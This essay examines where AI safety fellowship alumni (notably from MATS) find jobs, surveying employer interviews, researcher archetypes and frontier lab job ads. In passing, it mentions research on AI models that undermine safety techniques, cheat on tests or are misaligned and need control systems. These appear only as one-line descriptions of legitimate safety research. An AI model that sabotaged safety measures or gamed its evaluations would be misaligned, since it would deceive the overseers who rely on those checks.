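# Where AI safety fellows find jobs, and whether employers' needs shaped their training

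## The fellowships, the employers and the question

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. An AI safety fellowship is a funded, fixed-term program in which newcomers to this research work under an experienced mentor, usually for a few months and towards a paper or similar work. Many alumni take jobs at the companies that train the most capable AI models, government bodies that test those models, or nonprofit research groups.

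The largest fellowship, MATS, began in the winter of 2021–22 as a program for theorists, people who study alignment by mathematics and argument. By 2026 its largest part trained people to run experiments on existing AI models. Experimenters were also the people employers most wanted to hire. It is hard to establish whether employers' wishes caused the change in training, even though the two coincide.

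### How MATS works

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, the name MATS (2026) used in a study of its own admissions. Applicants first choose one or more of the seven current tracks, which are broad research areas: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Those who pass the early stages apply to streams, each a group around one mentor or one research agenda, and the mentors rank the applicants they would like to take. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors have had a say in selection since the first summer, when the organizers asked each of them for SERI's selection questions. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for Summer 2026.

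The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally full time, in Berkeley or London. Each fellow and mentor choose a project early and meet for at least an hour a week. A research manager on the MATS staff also checks in, helps when a project stalls and can advise on careers and applications. Fellows receive housing, a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week in computing resources, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. They usually write a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end.

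MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that about three quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work from the main phase. Because the extension is much longer than the main phase, it makes up roughly 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in the program. A fellow may thus spend more than a year on one mentor's agenda, and learns mostly from that work rather than from a common syllabus.

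The mentor still matters when fellows look for jobs. Hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with them. They relied less on credentials, interviews and even publications.

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants worked ten hours a week through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and expanded one existing piece of alignment research. The first full-scale cohort, in Summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The fifth cohort, in Winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, by MATS's count. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors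 in Summer 2026.

Over those four years the number of fellows roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentors rose about fourteenfold. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and just over one in 2026. Some of the rise in mentors may reflect shared supervision, since several researchers can co-mentor one project in the largest streams. Even so, every new mentor brought a research agenda, and MATS had to recruit most of its hundred mentors after 2022. In 2026 MATS also moved to three cohorts a year. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part.

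### Other programs

Several other programs train the same kind of person or prepare people for MATS. Most appear in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field.

- LASR Labs, in London, puts small teams on a technical safety project for 13 weeks and takes it through to publication.
- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp of four to five weeks for engineers moving into alignment. It teaches skills and is less of a research program than the others.
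- ERA, in Cambridge, England, runs a 10-week fellowship that covers governance as well as technical safety.
- Astra, at the Constellation research center in Berkeley, lasts five months and is for people moving into full-time safety work or founding an organization.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program belongs to a frontier lab, so the trainer is also a possible employer.
- SPAR offers part-time, remote research projects with a mentor, and PIBBSS draws researchers into AI safety from other sciences. MATS recommends both as preparation.
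- Iliad runs a fellowship and an intensive course with a mathematical bent.
- The MATS Residency, a newer offshoot of MATS, pays salaries for 6 to 24 months to researchers who already have an agenda of their own.

### Who hires the alumni

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable models. They employ safety researchers who can work on those models from within the company. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

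The nonprofits' work is more varied. Redwood Research develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and METR measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous that might be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was long the best-known organization working on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealized agents reason, decide and pursue goals. MATS lists all four nonprofits among its alumni's employers, along with UK AISI and the three labs.

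However, an employer's name is a poor indicator of the work an alumnus does there. Naci Cankaya, an alumnus at MIRI, works on ways to verify international agreements about AI, which is neither agent foundations nor experimental machine learning.

### Engineers, scientists and theorists

A research engineer builds and runs experiments and the software they need. Much of the week is spent on code, including setting up models, launching runs, and finding out why runs failed before trying again. The work can also involve invention. In DeepMind's job advertisement *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, the task was to "design, implement, and empirically validate algorithms".

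A research scientist spends more time deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and writing them up. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, similarly distinguishes contributors to empirical research, who must be very good programmers, from research leads, who program less. Leads need more research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

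The roles of engineer and scientist overlap. In 2025 Google DeepMind invited applications for its safety team under the two titles. In 2026 it described a single role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science, and it expected even the researchers to be fairly skilled engineers.

A theorist's week is quite different. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, a job notice from 2025, describes researchers who work mostly alone, often on problems close to pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. They spend about a quarter of their time collaborating and discuss research priorities at a weekly group meeting. The center then had four permanent team members. Few such jobs exist, and 80,000 Hours finds them especially scarce for people who want to contribute to theory without leading it.

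The jobs of engineer, scientist and theorist do not correspond exactly to empirical and theoretical research. Empirical research uses experiments on existing AI models to study safety. It includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can or will do) and oversight (finding ways to supervise models, including ones more capable than their supervisors). Theoretical research relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual argument.

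MATS tells applicants that the Empirical track is for those whose "primary tool is ML engineering", meaning building and running machine-learning systems. Yet some of the track's work needs fairly little engineering. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, includes among his methods reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and carefully intervening on it. For instance, an experimenter could change one step and see whether the answer changes. The hard part is knowing what to look for and what a changed answer would show.

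Theory research can also involve experiments. One stream in the Theory track at MATS studies when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct. It mainly produces definitions and theorems, but its researchers also test their intuitions on frontier models and on tiny "fruit-fly" models, and their papers often pair a theorem with an experiment. Another stream, which builds simplified mathematical models of deep learning, is listed under both Theory and Empirical. Any measure of how far a program has shifted between theory and empirical work therefore depends partly on how such streams are classified.

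### The demand explanation and its rivals

The organizers of the 2021 pilot wanted more people to work on alignment theory, which SERI described as work that tries to "reason about alignment from first principles" rather than run experiments. The Empirical track, now the largest at MATS, is instead based on the belief that progress comes from hands-on work with real models and that reasoning from first principles is not enough.

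The demand explanation is that programs trained experimenters because employers wanted to hire them. MATS has given some support for this. Its co-executive director Ryan Kidd wrote in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) that MATS follows the field so that the program keeps meeting "the talent needs of safety teams". MATS interviewed 31 people about those needs in the winter and spring of 2024. In its later round of interviews, it found a strong preference for Iterators, its word for researchers who move quickly through experiments on an established agenda. But MATS had already reached its fifth cohort when the first interviews took place. If employers shaped the earlier cohorts, MATS must have learned what they wanted in some less formal way.

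There are four rival explanations for the change. The first is the supply of mentors. Fellows in a stream learn to do what its mentor does, so if most of the available mentors run experiments, most fellows will too. The second is funders' preferences, since fellowships depend on grants and may grow in the directions their donors favor. The third is applicants' wishes, since applicants choose their own tracks and may arrive wanting to experiment on the models they have read about. The fourth is that the people who run the programs, and the mentors who teach in them, think experiments are better research, regardless of who is hiring.

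Not everyone holds that belief. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argued in *Returning to ARC* that the safety community undervalues ambitious theoretical work, and estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Someone who shares this view could want more theorists even if no lab planned to hire them.

The explanations also overlap. A mentor employed by Anthropic both adds to the supply of mentors and represents an employer. An applicant may choose experiments because that is where the jobs are, so that demand shapes the applicant's preference. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the pilot and has remained a donor to MATS, and a donor may favor experimental work because safety teams are short of people to do it. The demand explanation holds only if the programs would have trained more theorists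 had employers wanted theorists, with the mentors, donors and convictions otherwise much the same. Evidence that employers wanted experimenters and that programs produced them is not enough to show this.

Nobody can rerun the history to check, but four kinds of evidence would count in favor of the demand explanation.

Timing is the simplest test. If employers shaped the training, their hiring needs should have changed before it did. If the streams turned to experiments before employers wanted experimenters, employers can hardly have caused the turn, unless the programs saw the demand coming. Even if employers' needs changed first, that would be weak evidence of their influence, because capable language models gave both employers and mentors something new to experiment on, and employers may have reacted sooner.

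It would also help if the programs gave hiring as their reason. Kidd's remark does this, but only as a general statement of purpose. It would be much better evidence if a program said it had added a track, or turned down a mentor, because of what employers were looking for. Even then, the claim would deserve some skepticism, since a program that depends on donations has good reason to present itself as meeting a need.

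There should also be an identifiable route by which employers' wishes reach decisions about who mentors, who gets in and what fellows work on. One example is a lab researcher who picks fellows and proposes their projects. General awareness among program staff that labs are hiring engineers is a much looser route, and much harder to trace.

Finally, if employers' needs shaped the training, programs that face the same job market should change in the same way. The comparison is most informative when the programs have different mentors and donors, because programs that share them would tend to change together anyway. A program that kept to theory while its alumni looked for work at the same labs and institutes would be evidence against a strong form of the demand explanation, though it might also show only that a few theory jobs are enough to sustain a small program.

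## What employers told MATS they needed, 2024 and 2025

MATS has interviewed employers about their hiring needs twice, in early 2024 and in the last quarter of 2025. Before 2024, it followed the field more casually. In their write-up of the first round, yams (a forum username), Jones, Kidd and colleagues explained that the field had grown too large for MATS to keep relying on a few people's intuition.

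### Three kinds of researcher

In the first round, MATS held 31 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. It promised all of them anonymity. MATS wanted to check the common claim that AI safety's greatest shortage is of research leaders, which turned out to be only partly true. Mid-sized organizations did want more leadership, but even there, skill with people often mattered more than research insight.

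To compare the answers, yams and colleagues described three archetypes.

An Iterator is a strong experimenter who sets up quick tests and uses each result to choose the next one. The main example was the safety researcher Ethan Perez. Experienced Iterators can often predict an experiment's result, and they know exactly what they would run next if they had more computing time. Beginners may work on a question simply because they have heard it is useful, but they become choosier with practice.

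A Connector is a conceptual thinker who links theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments, and may open a new line of research by doing so. Examples included Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose them based on their own theory of the problem. They usually take a long time to become productive because they first have to absorb many competing ideas and argue about them with others in the field.

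An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes most by managing people and projects. On Jacob Haimes's podcast, *Into AI Safety*, Kidd compared Amplifiers to technical program managers in the wider technology industry. Most of MATS's staff are Amplifiers.

These types are loose, and yams and colleagues warned that experienced researchers often fit more than one. The types also leave out some people, such as a mathematician who spends years proving theorems within an established theoretical agenda. This person is not an Iterator, because Iterators are experimenters, and is not much of a Connector, because they have no new agenda and may have no interest in experiments. Low demand for Connectors is therefore not quite the same as low demand for theorists.

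### Who wanted whom

The interviews produced a ranking for each of four kinds of employment:

| Where the researcher would work | Wanted more | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
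| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because their safety teams had a long backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. These researchers could plan a series of experiments and get through it without stopping to write up every intermediate result. Nearly every role also required very good software skills. According to yams and colleagues, many developers would risk being overwhelmed by a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

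The smallest organizations also wanted Iterators, though not necessarily very experienced ones. They had little use for Amplifiers, because money was short and the founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves. As an organization approached 20 staff, it needed someone to run projects and look after researchers. That person did not have to be especially fast at experiments or full of ideas. Several growing organizations had hoped for a manager with research vision, but had noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to look for people skills and leave the vision to their existing leaders.

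Small organizations rarely wanted another Connector because the founder was usually one already. They existed to pursue the founder's idea and hired people to help carry it out. A second Connector would bring their own idea, and could contribute only as far as the founder agreed with it. When asked whether the organization could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

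Kidd gave a simpler reason in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said hardly anyone hires Connectors because the good ones are already well known and have jobs, often running their own organizations. If so, a newcomer who wants to become a Connector faces a gap of several years, because employers want an experienced researcher and few will pay for the time it takes to become one.

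Independent researchers depend on grants instead of employers, so the last row of the table reflects what their funders told MATS. The funders would rather have seen more proposals within a few promising directions than many speculative new agendas. MATS reasonably inferred that they would also prefer Iterators, but the funders did not say so directly.

Universities do not appear in the table. Their representatives also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the labs and small organizations did, because the groups study different things. Labs and most small safety organizations mainly study the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Academics treat it as one of several viable approaches to AI. They especially value work that relates transformers to the field's older concepts and literature, and Connectors are good at making those links.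 MATS left AI governance organizations out of the comparison because it had too few answers from them.

Few employers wanted Connectors, but many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that applicants' own wishes were pushing the programs towards experiments, at least by 2024. It fits better with the idea that employers' demand was doing so, and MATS concluded from the interviews that it should favor Iterators.

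### Little room for theory

In a footnote, yams and colleagues wrote that they saw "few opportunities for those pursuing non-prosaic, theoretical AI safety research". "Prosaic" research assumes that advanced AI will resemble the systems people already know how to build, so the footnote is about theory remote from current systems, such as much of agent foundations. They attributed the lack of openings to the dominance of prosaic work among both employers and funders.

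The footnote is good evidence of what MATS believed in 2024 but a weaker measure of demand, partly because of how yams and colleagues defined technical AI safety. Their definition included theory, but in practice favored theory with a strong basis in experiment. If the interviewers chose people with that definition in mind, they would have met fewer employers of pure theorists. Kidd also told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had approached the most senior safety person it could reach at every organization it could find that was hiring, which would have excluded a small theory group with no vacancies.

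### Objections to asking employers

When the study appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that MATS had asked only existing organizations. The reader wrote that asking them how many Connectors they need "feels a bit like asking a company how many CEOs ...". A company wants one CEO and already has one, so its answer doesn't show whether the world has enough people who could start companies.

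One author largely accepted this. They had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations, because that depends on difficult questions about overall AI safety strategy. The study therefore measures vacancies. Connectors who found organizations don't fill vacancies, so a field could be desperately short of new agendas without any hiring manager mentioning it.

The objection matters a great deal for deciding what kind of researcher the field should train. It matters less for whether employers shaped the programs, since a program can follow a misleading signal as easily as an accurate one. It also matters less for fellows who need a job within a few months of finishing, since most of the jobs open to them are at existing organizations.

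Another reader doubted that employers' needs are a good guide to impact. The reader argued that if a hundred people already work on interpretability, they have probably done much of the easy work, and each additional Iterator will add less. The author replied that plenty of easy work remained, and that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". The author added that each research agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if it had the managers and, to a lesser extent, the money.

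Taken literally, that remark would mean that one or two of every sixty or so hires were Connectors. But it is one author's paraphrase of several conversations, and the study does not report how many interviewees preferred each type or how strongly. The author also put a time frame on the advice, which was to favor Iterators and Amplifiers "for at least a few months". The author still thought a mixed team was best, and that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would achieve more in interpretability than thirty Iterators.

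A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the ranking for labs. The team considered managers its most important hire at the time, and was struggling to find experienced managers who had worked in research or engineering and were enthusiastic about its agenda. The team member also thought the study underrated research engineers, without whom the team's recent paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible.

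The author thought a team could need a manager most urgently and still need many more Iterators, because each manager makes room for another five to ten. A new safety team would need one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators, and labs can often promote these managers from within. The author regarded research engineering as largely an Iterator's job, and guessed that MATS fellows who worked on evaluations or oversight could later do it well.

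This answer shows that the rankings are ambiguous, because "prioritized over" could mean that employers wanted more people of one type or that they would pay more for the next one. The number of people matters more to a program choosing the make-up of a cohort, and the author's figures favor Iterators by about five to one. The point about research engineers is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that "Iterator" covers two jobs that labs often advertise separately. Training people to choose good experiments would not necessarily prepare them to build the systems the experiments run on. But both jobs are experimental, so the distinction does little to improve theorists' position.

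The promise of anonymity probably made interviewees franker, but it also means that nobody outside MATS can tell how many came from the same lab or how many were MATS mentors. If many were mentors, the study would partly record the views of people who were already training the fellows.

### Too few people to supervise

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews and wrote the report. The interviewees came from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work, and a smaller number were about governance. MATS described the result as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, so it has the same weakness as the first exercise.

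Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but their main complaint was a lack of senior people who could supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many before the quality of the work suffers, and extra money does not change this quickly. Technical organizations had therefore become extremely selective and mostly hired people who could work with very little guidance from the start. Some larger organizations had people free to supervise, but internal bureaucracy kept them from getting approval for new posts.

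Kidd described the same problem at the labs. He told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one member of Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. That team was tripling in size every year. A team growing that fast has to judge whether each candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and can soon manage others. Kidd said many people retrain for AI safety and still fail to find a job, although employers need staff and have the money to hire them.

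The shortage helps explain why employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate above everything else. A bad hire uses up supervision that they cannot replace. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. A fellowship lets an employer, or a mentor the employer trusts, watch someone work for several months.

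Some interviewees found that even a three-month project often failed to distinguish researchers who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week trial that would let them screen four or five times as many candidates, at the expense of the research. Employers also suggested that mentors give each fellow a structured assessment at the end of the program, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

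The two rounds suggest that the seniority employers wanted changed more than the type of researcher. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that even an inexperienced Iterator could contribute a lot to a team with many experiments to run, and small organizations were willing to hire people with only some experience. By late 2025, Iterators who needed close guidance were much harder to place. The supply of juniors was growing, and Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected research fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Although employers prefer Iterators, they may not be able to hire all those the programs train.

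BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports the finding about seniority. Hiring managers in research, policy and communications told BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, that they struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks.

Evidence from elsewhere is less clear about demand for iterators. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) drew on answers from 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI. They had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Iterators were not among the four. *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* likewise cites two surveys in which employers struggled most to fill senior posts in management and operations.

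These results are compatible with MATS's because the questions were different. An organization may hire ten experimenters with little difficulty and then spend a year looking for one chief of staff. The 80,000 Hours survey also covered much more than technical research. Still, the evidence that employers prefer Iterators comes mainly from MATS's own interviews. Zurek, who tried to collect everything published on hiring in the field over about three years, warned that most of the available information comes from MATS and Kidd, which may bias it in ways that are hard to predict. Job advertisements are a useful check because employers write them for their own purposes.

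The demand for managers also offers a small test of the idea that programs simply train whomever employers want. Growing organizations already ranked Amplifiers first in 2024, so some programs should have begun to train them in large numbers. Yet Kidd told Haimes that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into such roles and that the field had no clear way of producing people for them. He called this the low-hanging fruit of the field. The test is weak, however, because a research fellowship may be a poor place to teach management. In 2024 yams and colleagues had observed that people learn to manage mainly by working, often in other industries.

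### Research and production at the labs

The 2025 interviews also showed that frontier labs divide safety work into two kinds of job. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into the models that customers use. MATS called the second kind implementation or production work.

Production work is difficult because a change that makes harmful answers rarer may also make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to the interviewees, nobody can properly study this problem outside a frontier lab. The work also takes software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. The labs therefore fill most of these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems.

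Fellows have a better chance at the research posts, particularly if they have special expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to safety. So a considerable part of the labs' demand for engineers is hard for a fellowship to meet. When a lab executive says the company needs more engineers for safety, the company may not want more MATS fellows.

To narrow the gap, employers suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they could learn to navigate other people's code and coordinate changes with colleagues. They also wanted fellows to judge how carefully to write a piece of code based on how long it will be used. Most of all, they wanted research taste, which they considered perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach.

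### What employers expect AI to change

In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future hiring differed. By late 2025 the predictions agreed much more, because AI had begun to do part of the work. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that how they worked had "completely changed" within three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features on their own.

Writing code with AI had so far helped senior engineers more than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed when the AI's code was badly designed and told it how to fix the problem. Juniors more often accepted code that the team later had to rewrite. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research taste and strategic judgment, people who work well with others, and people who can direct many AI systems at once.

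Iterators spend much of their day running experiments, which AI can increasingly take over. A majority of the technical organizations interviewed in 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI handled more of the daily execution. MATS did not say how many of the 23 were technical organizations, so the size of this majority is unknown. MATS went somewhat further than the employers and suggested that people who set new research agendas might already be worth more to the field than additional people to work on existing ones.

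Kidd drew a different conclusion from the same trend. In January 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone still most wanted to hire Iterators, but that Amplifiers would probably overtake them in the next year or two. He reasoned that if AI lowers the technical skill needed to contribute, the scarce ability becomes management, including of AI agents. He added that this depended on his expectations about AI progress. In both forecasts, pure execution loses value, but they differ on whether ideas or management will then be scarcest.

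A reader of the 2025 report asked how well the 2024 one had held up, since fellows might prepare for Connector and Amplifier jobs that never appear. MATS replied that it had made no formal assessment, but its impression was that the three archetypes remained sound while the emphasis was shifting. Labs still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. They had started to look for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. Judging by the past, MATS expected its new predictions to be "directionally correct, but subject to change" and proposed to check them in two years.

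The 2024 study described employers' current needs and contained no agreed forecast that could be checked later. The second round found the same preference for Iterators, but the same organization had asked the questions and sorted the answers into the same three types. The prediction about Connectors is the first that can be checked, at the end of 2027.

The programs cannot wait until then. A fellow who started at MATS in Summer 2026 and stayed for a full-year extension would be looking for work in the second half of 2027. If employers are right about Connectors, a program that selects fellows for today's vacancies will be training many of them for jobs that AI will soon take over. But preparing fellows for the predicted vacancies means relying on a forecast from an unknown number of employers, few of whom were yet hiring Connectors.

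## What frontier labs asked for in their hiring calls

Web searches in late 2026 found 26 relevant hiring calls from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, dating from 2022 to 2026. Seventeen were for researchers and engineers in or close to safety, two for program managers, and seven for people to join fixed-term programs. They are not a representative sample. Only two of the 17 research ads came from Anthropic, although the company had about 50 open safety positions in autumn 2026, according to a *Fortune* count reported in UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero*. Several of the other research ads are undated copies on job boards.

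The ads match MATS's interviews on the main point, which is that the labs wanted people who could run experiments on AI models. The searches found no staff post for someone whose main output would be proofs or conceptual arguments.

### Skills, tests and credentials

Of five recent calls, two are for staff: Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The other three offer temporary places. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April. On its alignment blog, Anthropic described a Residency for established technical leaders, and it posted a matching job ad in October (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* is a four-month post for philosophers and scholars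 in several other fields.

| Call | Skills or experience | Test | PhD or papers | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Significant engineering; some empirical AI research | Interviews in Python | Not necessary; papers help | No mention |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety engineer | Three years in software or machine learning; work with research teams | No mention | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | No mention |
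| OpenAI, Safety Fellowship | Research ability, technical judgment, execution | No mention | No specific credentials | No mention; prefers empirical work |
| Anthropic, Residency | Leading ambitious technical work | Technical assessment | Not necessary; papers help | Open to mathematicians, for empirical work |
| Anthropic, Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | Expertise in the field; regular use of Claude Code, a coding tool | Usually a take-home exercise | PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent research | Ethics and formal epistemology, as material for tests |

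Anthropic's Alignment Science post is for someone who wants to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". In one sample project, researchers train a language model to undermine the company's safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds. Another uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to test debate between AI models. Applicants need significant engineering experience, but only some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety. A fellowship can provide the research experience and the familiarity with safety in a few months, but applicants have to get most of their engineering experience elsewhere. Anthropic also prefers people who like fast group projects more than long solo ones. That would suit few of the theorists at the Alignment Research Center, who mostly work alone.

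Anthropic gives a reason for the emphasis in a standard paragraph of its job ads: "We view AI research as an empirical science". The paragraph, which was still in *Technical Program Manager, Research* (2026) at the end of November, likens AI research to physics and biology. The comparison hardly rules out theorists, since physics has plenty of them, but it suggests that Anthropic's demand for experimenters partly reflects a belief about which research works. This makes it harder to tell whether fellows' training was shaped by employers' demand or by that belief.

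OpenAI's ads describe similar work, often closely connected to its products. *Researcher, Alignment Science* is for a team that studies how to train models to understand what users want and to report their own limitations honestly. The team publishes results and builds promising methods into the models that OpenAI releases. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is for a team that creates realistic demonstrations of how AI systems could go wrong. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* is for a team that studies the long-term question of how people could supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and also builds tools that monitor coding agents today.

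For a post on training and testing AI agents, OpenAI wanted "strong executors with excellent judgment" and did not require any experience in safety.

OpenAI's job titles have changed more than its description of the work. The company had posted an ad for a *Research Engineer, Alignment* by 2024. By late 2025 the title had become *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment*, and most of the company's safety ads in 2026 were for a "Researcher". Yet the ad for *Researcher, Alignment* introduces the team in the same words as the old engineer's ad, including the team's focus on risks "that we can quantify". The new title is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI began to want a different kind of person.

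The labs also wanted people who could organize research. OpenAI wanted a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* who could take on important projects that nobody else owned, write the plans and follow the work through. Anthropic wanted a program manager with a background in machine-learning research or engineering and offered $365,000 to $435,000 a year, which is within the range for its alignment researchers. Both jobs suit the people MATS calls Amplifiers, whom labs had ranked low in 2024.

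### An engineer and a scientist at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind still advertises for engineers and scientists under separate titles, and the clearest difference in the requirements is the degree. The AGI safety engineer post requires a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, while *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* requires a PhD in computer science, security or a related field. Google DeepMind accepts equivalent practical experience instead of either degree, so a strong candidate without a PhD could apply for either post.

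The duties are nearly the reverse of what the titles suggest. The engineer's first duty is to research new alignment methods and study how alignment fails. The second is to build control systems, which limit the harm a misaligned AI could do, and put them into production. The engineer also researches interpretability techniques and makes sure product teams adopt the research correctly.

The scientist's duties include raising AI agents' scores on leaderboards, debugging their performance and safety problems, and building new technology into prototypes, some of which have to be good enough for production. The scientist also asks product teams what they need, advises them on deployment, and turns solutions into reusable code for other teams at Google. A reader could easily guess the titles wrong from the duties alone.

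These posts are on different teams, which explains some of the difference. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, which closed in February 2025, is a closer match for the AGI safety engineer post. It asked scientists to "design, implement, and empirically validate" approaches to alignment, the same phrase used in the ad for a senior alignment engineer. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* describes the role as "Research Scientist / Research Engineer". Scientist posts usually call for more research training, but the experimental work is much the same.

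The senior roles are not more theoretical either. In June 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) advertised for a senior staff scientist to rethink how it trains its Gemini models to be safe, especially when they act as agents. The scientist would set a direction for others but also needed expertise in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* leads research on how models learn what people want. This question also has a philosophical side, but the lab approaches it through machine learning.

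Google DeepMind's AGI safety team gives conceptual argument an unusually large role in choosing its projects. It expects much of the research on current models not to carry over to the systems that pose serious risks, so it reasons about what future systems will be like and works backwards. But it still wants its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, so a fellow trained only in theory would not qualify. People with both conceptual and engineering skills are close to what MATS calls Connectors.

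### Openings for mathematicians and philosophers

A few calls invite people from theoretical subjects. Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which runs from January to May 2027, is for people with research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. It offers $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. Some of the work is conceptual, as fellows identify open problems in their field and use Anthropic's model, Claude, to make progress on them. They also design evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments, which are scored tasks for training a model.

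In one of Anthropic's sample projects, a philosopher writes hard cases in ethics or formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. Formal epistemology is close to agent foundations, but the philosopher's task is to test and improve Claude's reasoning about it. Anthropic lists AI safety among the subjects that need expert judgment, but none of its sample projects is about alignment theory.

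Anthropic runs a parallel fellowship for scientists and engineers, which admits mathematicians and physicists, and it cares more about their scientific judgment than their experience in machine learning. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reported that a pilot earlier in 2026 took more than 20 fellows. Their datasets and tests now contribute to Claude's training and evaluation. The new fellows will look for long problems that Claude handles poorly, then build simulations and tests that a model cannot easily cheat. Anthropic wants the mathematicians for their knowledge of mathematics, and their work may produce a better mathematical assistant without any new theory of safety.

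Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026) is somewhat closer to theory. The scientist studies how AI might develop after AGI, including what could speed it up and what hard limits it might meet. Much of the work involves numerical forecasts, tests for superhuman systems, and scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the resources it uses. The job might appeal to a mathematician, but it has more in common with statistics than with agent foundations.

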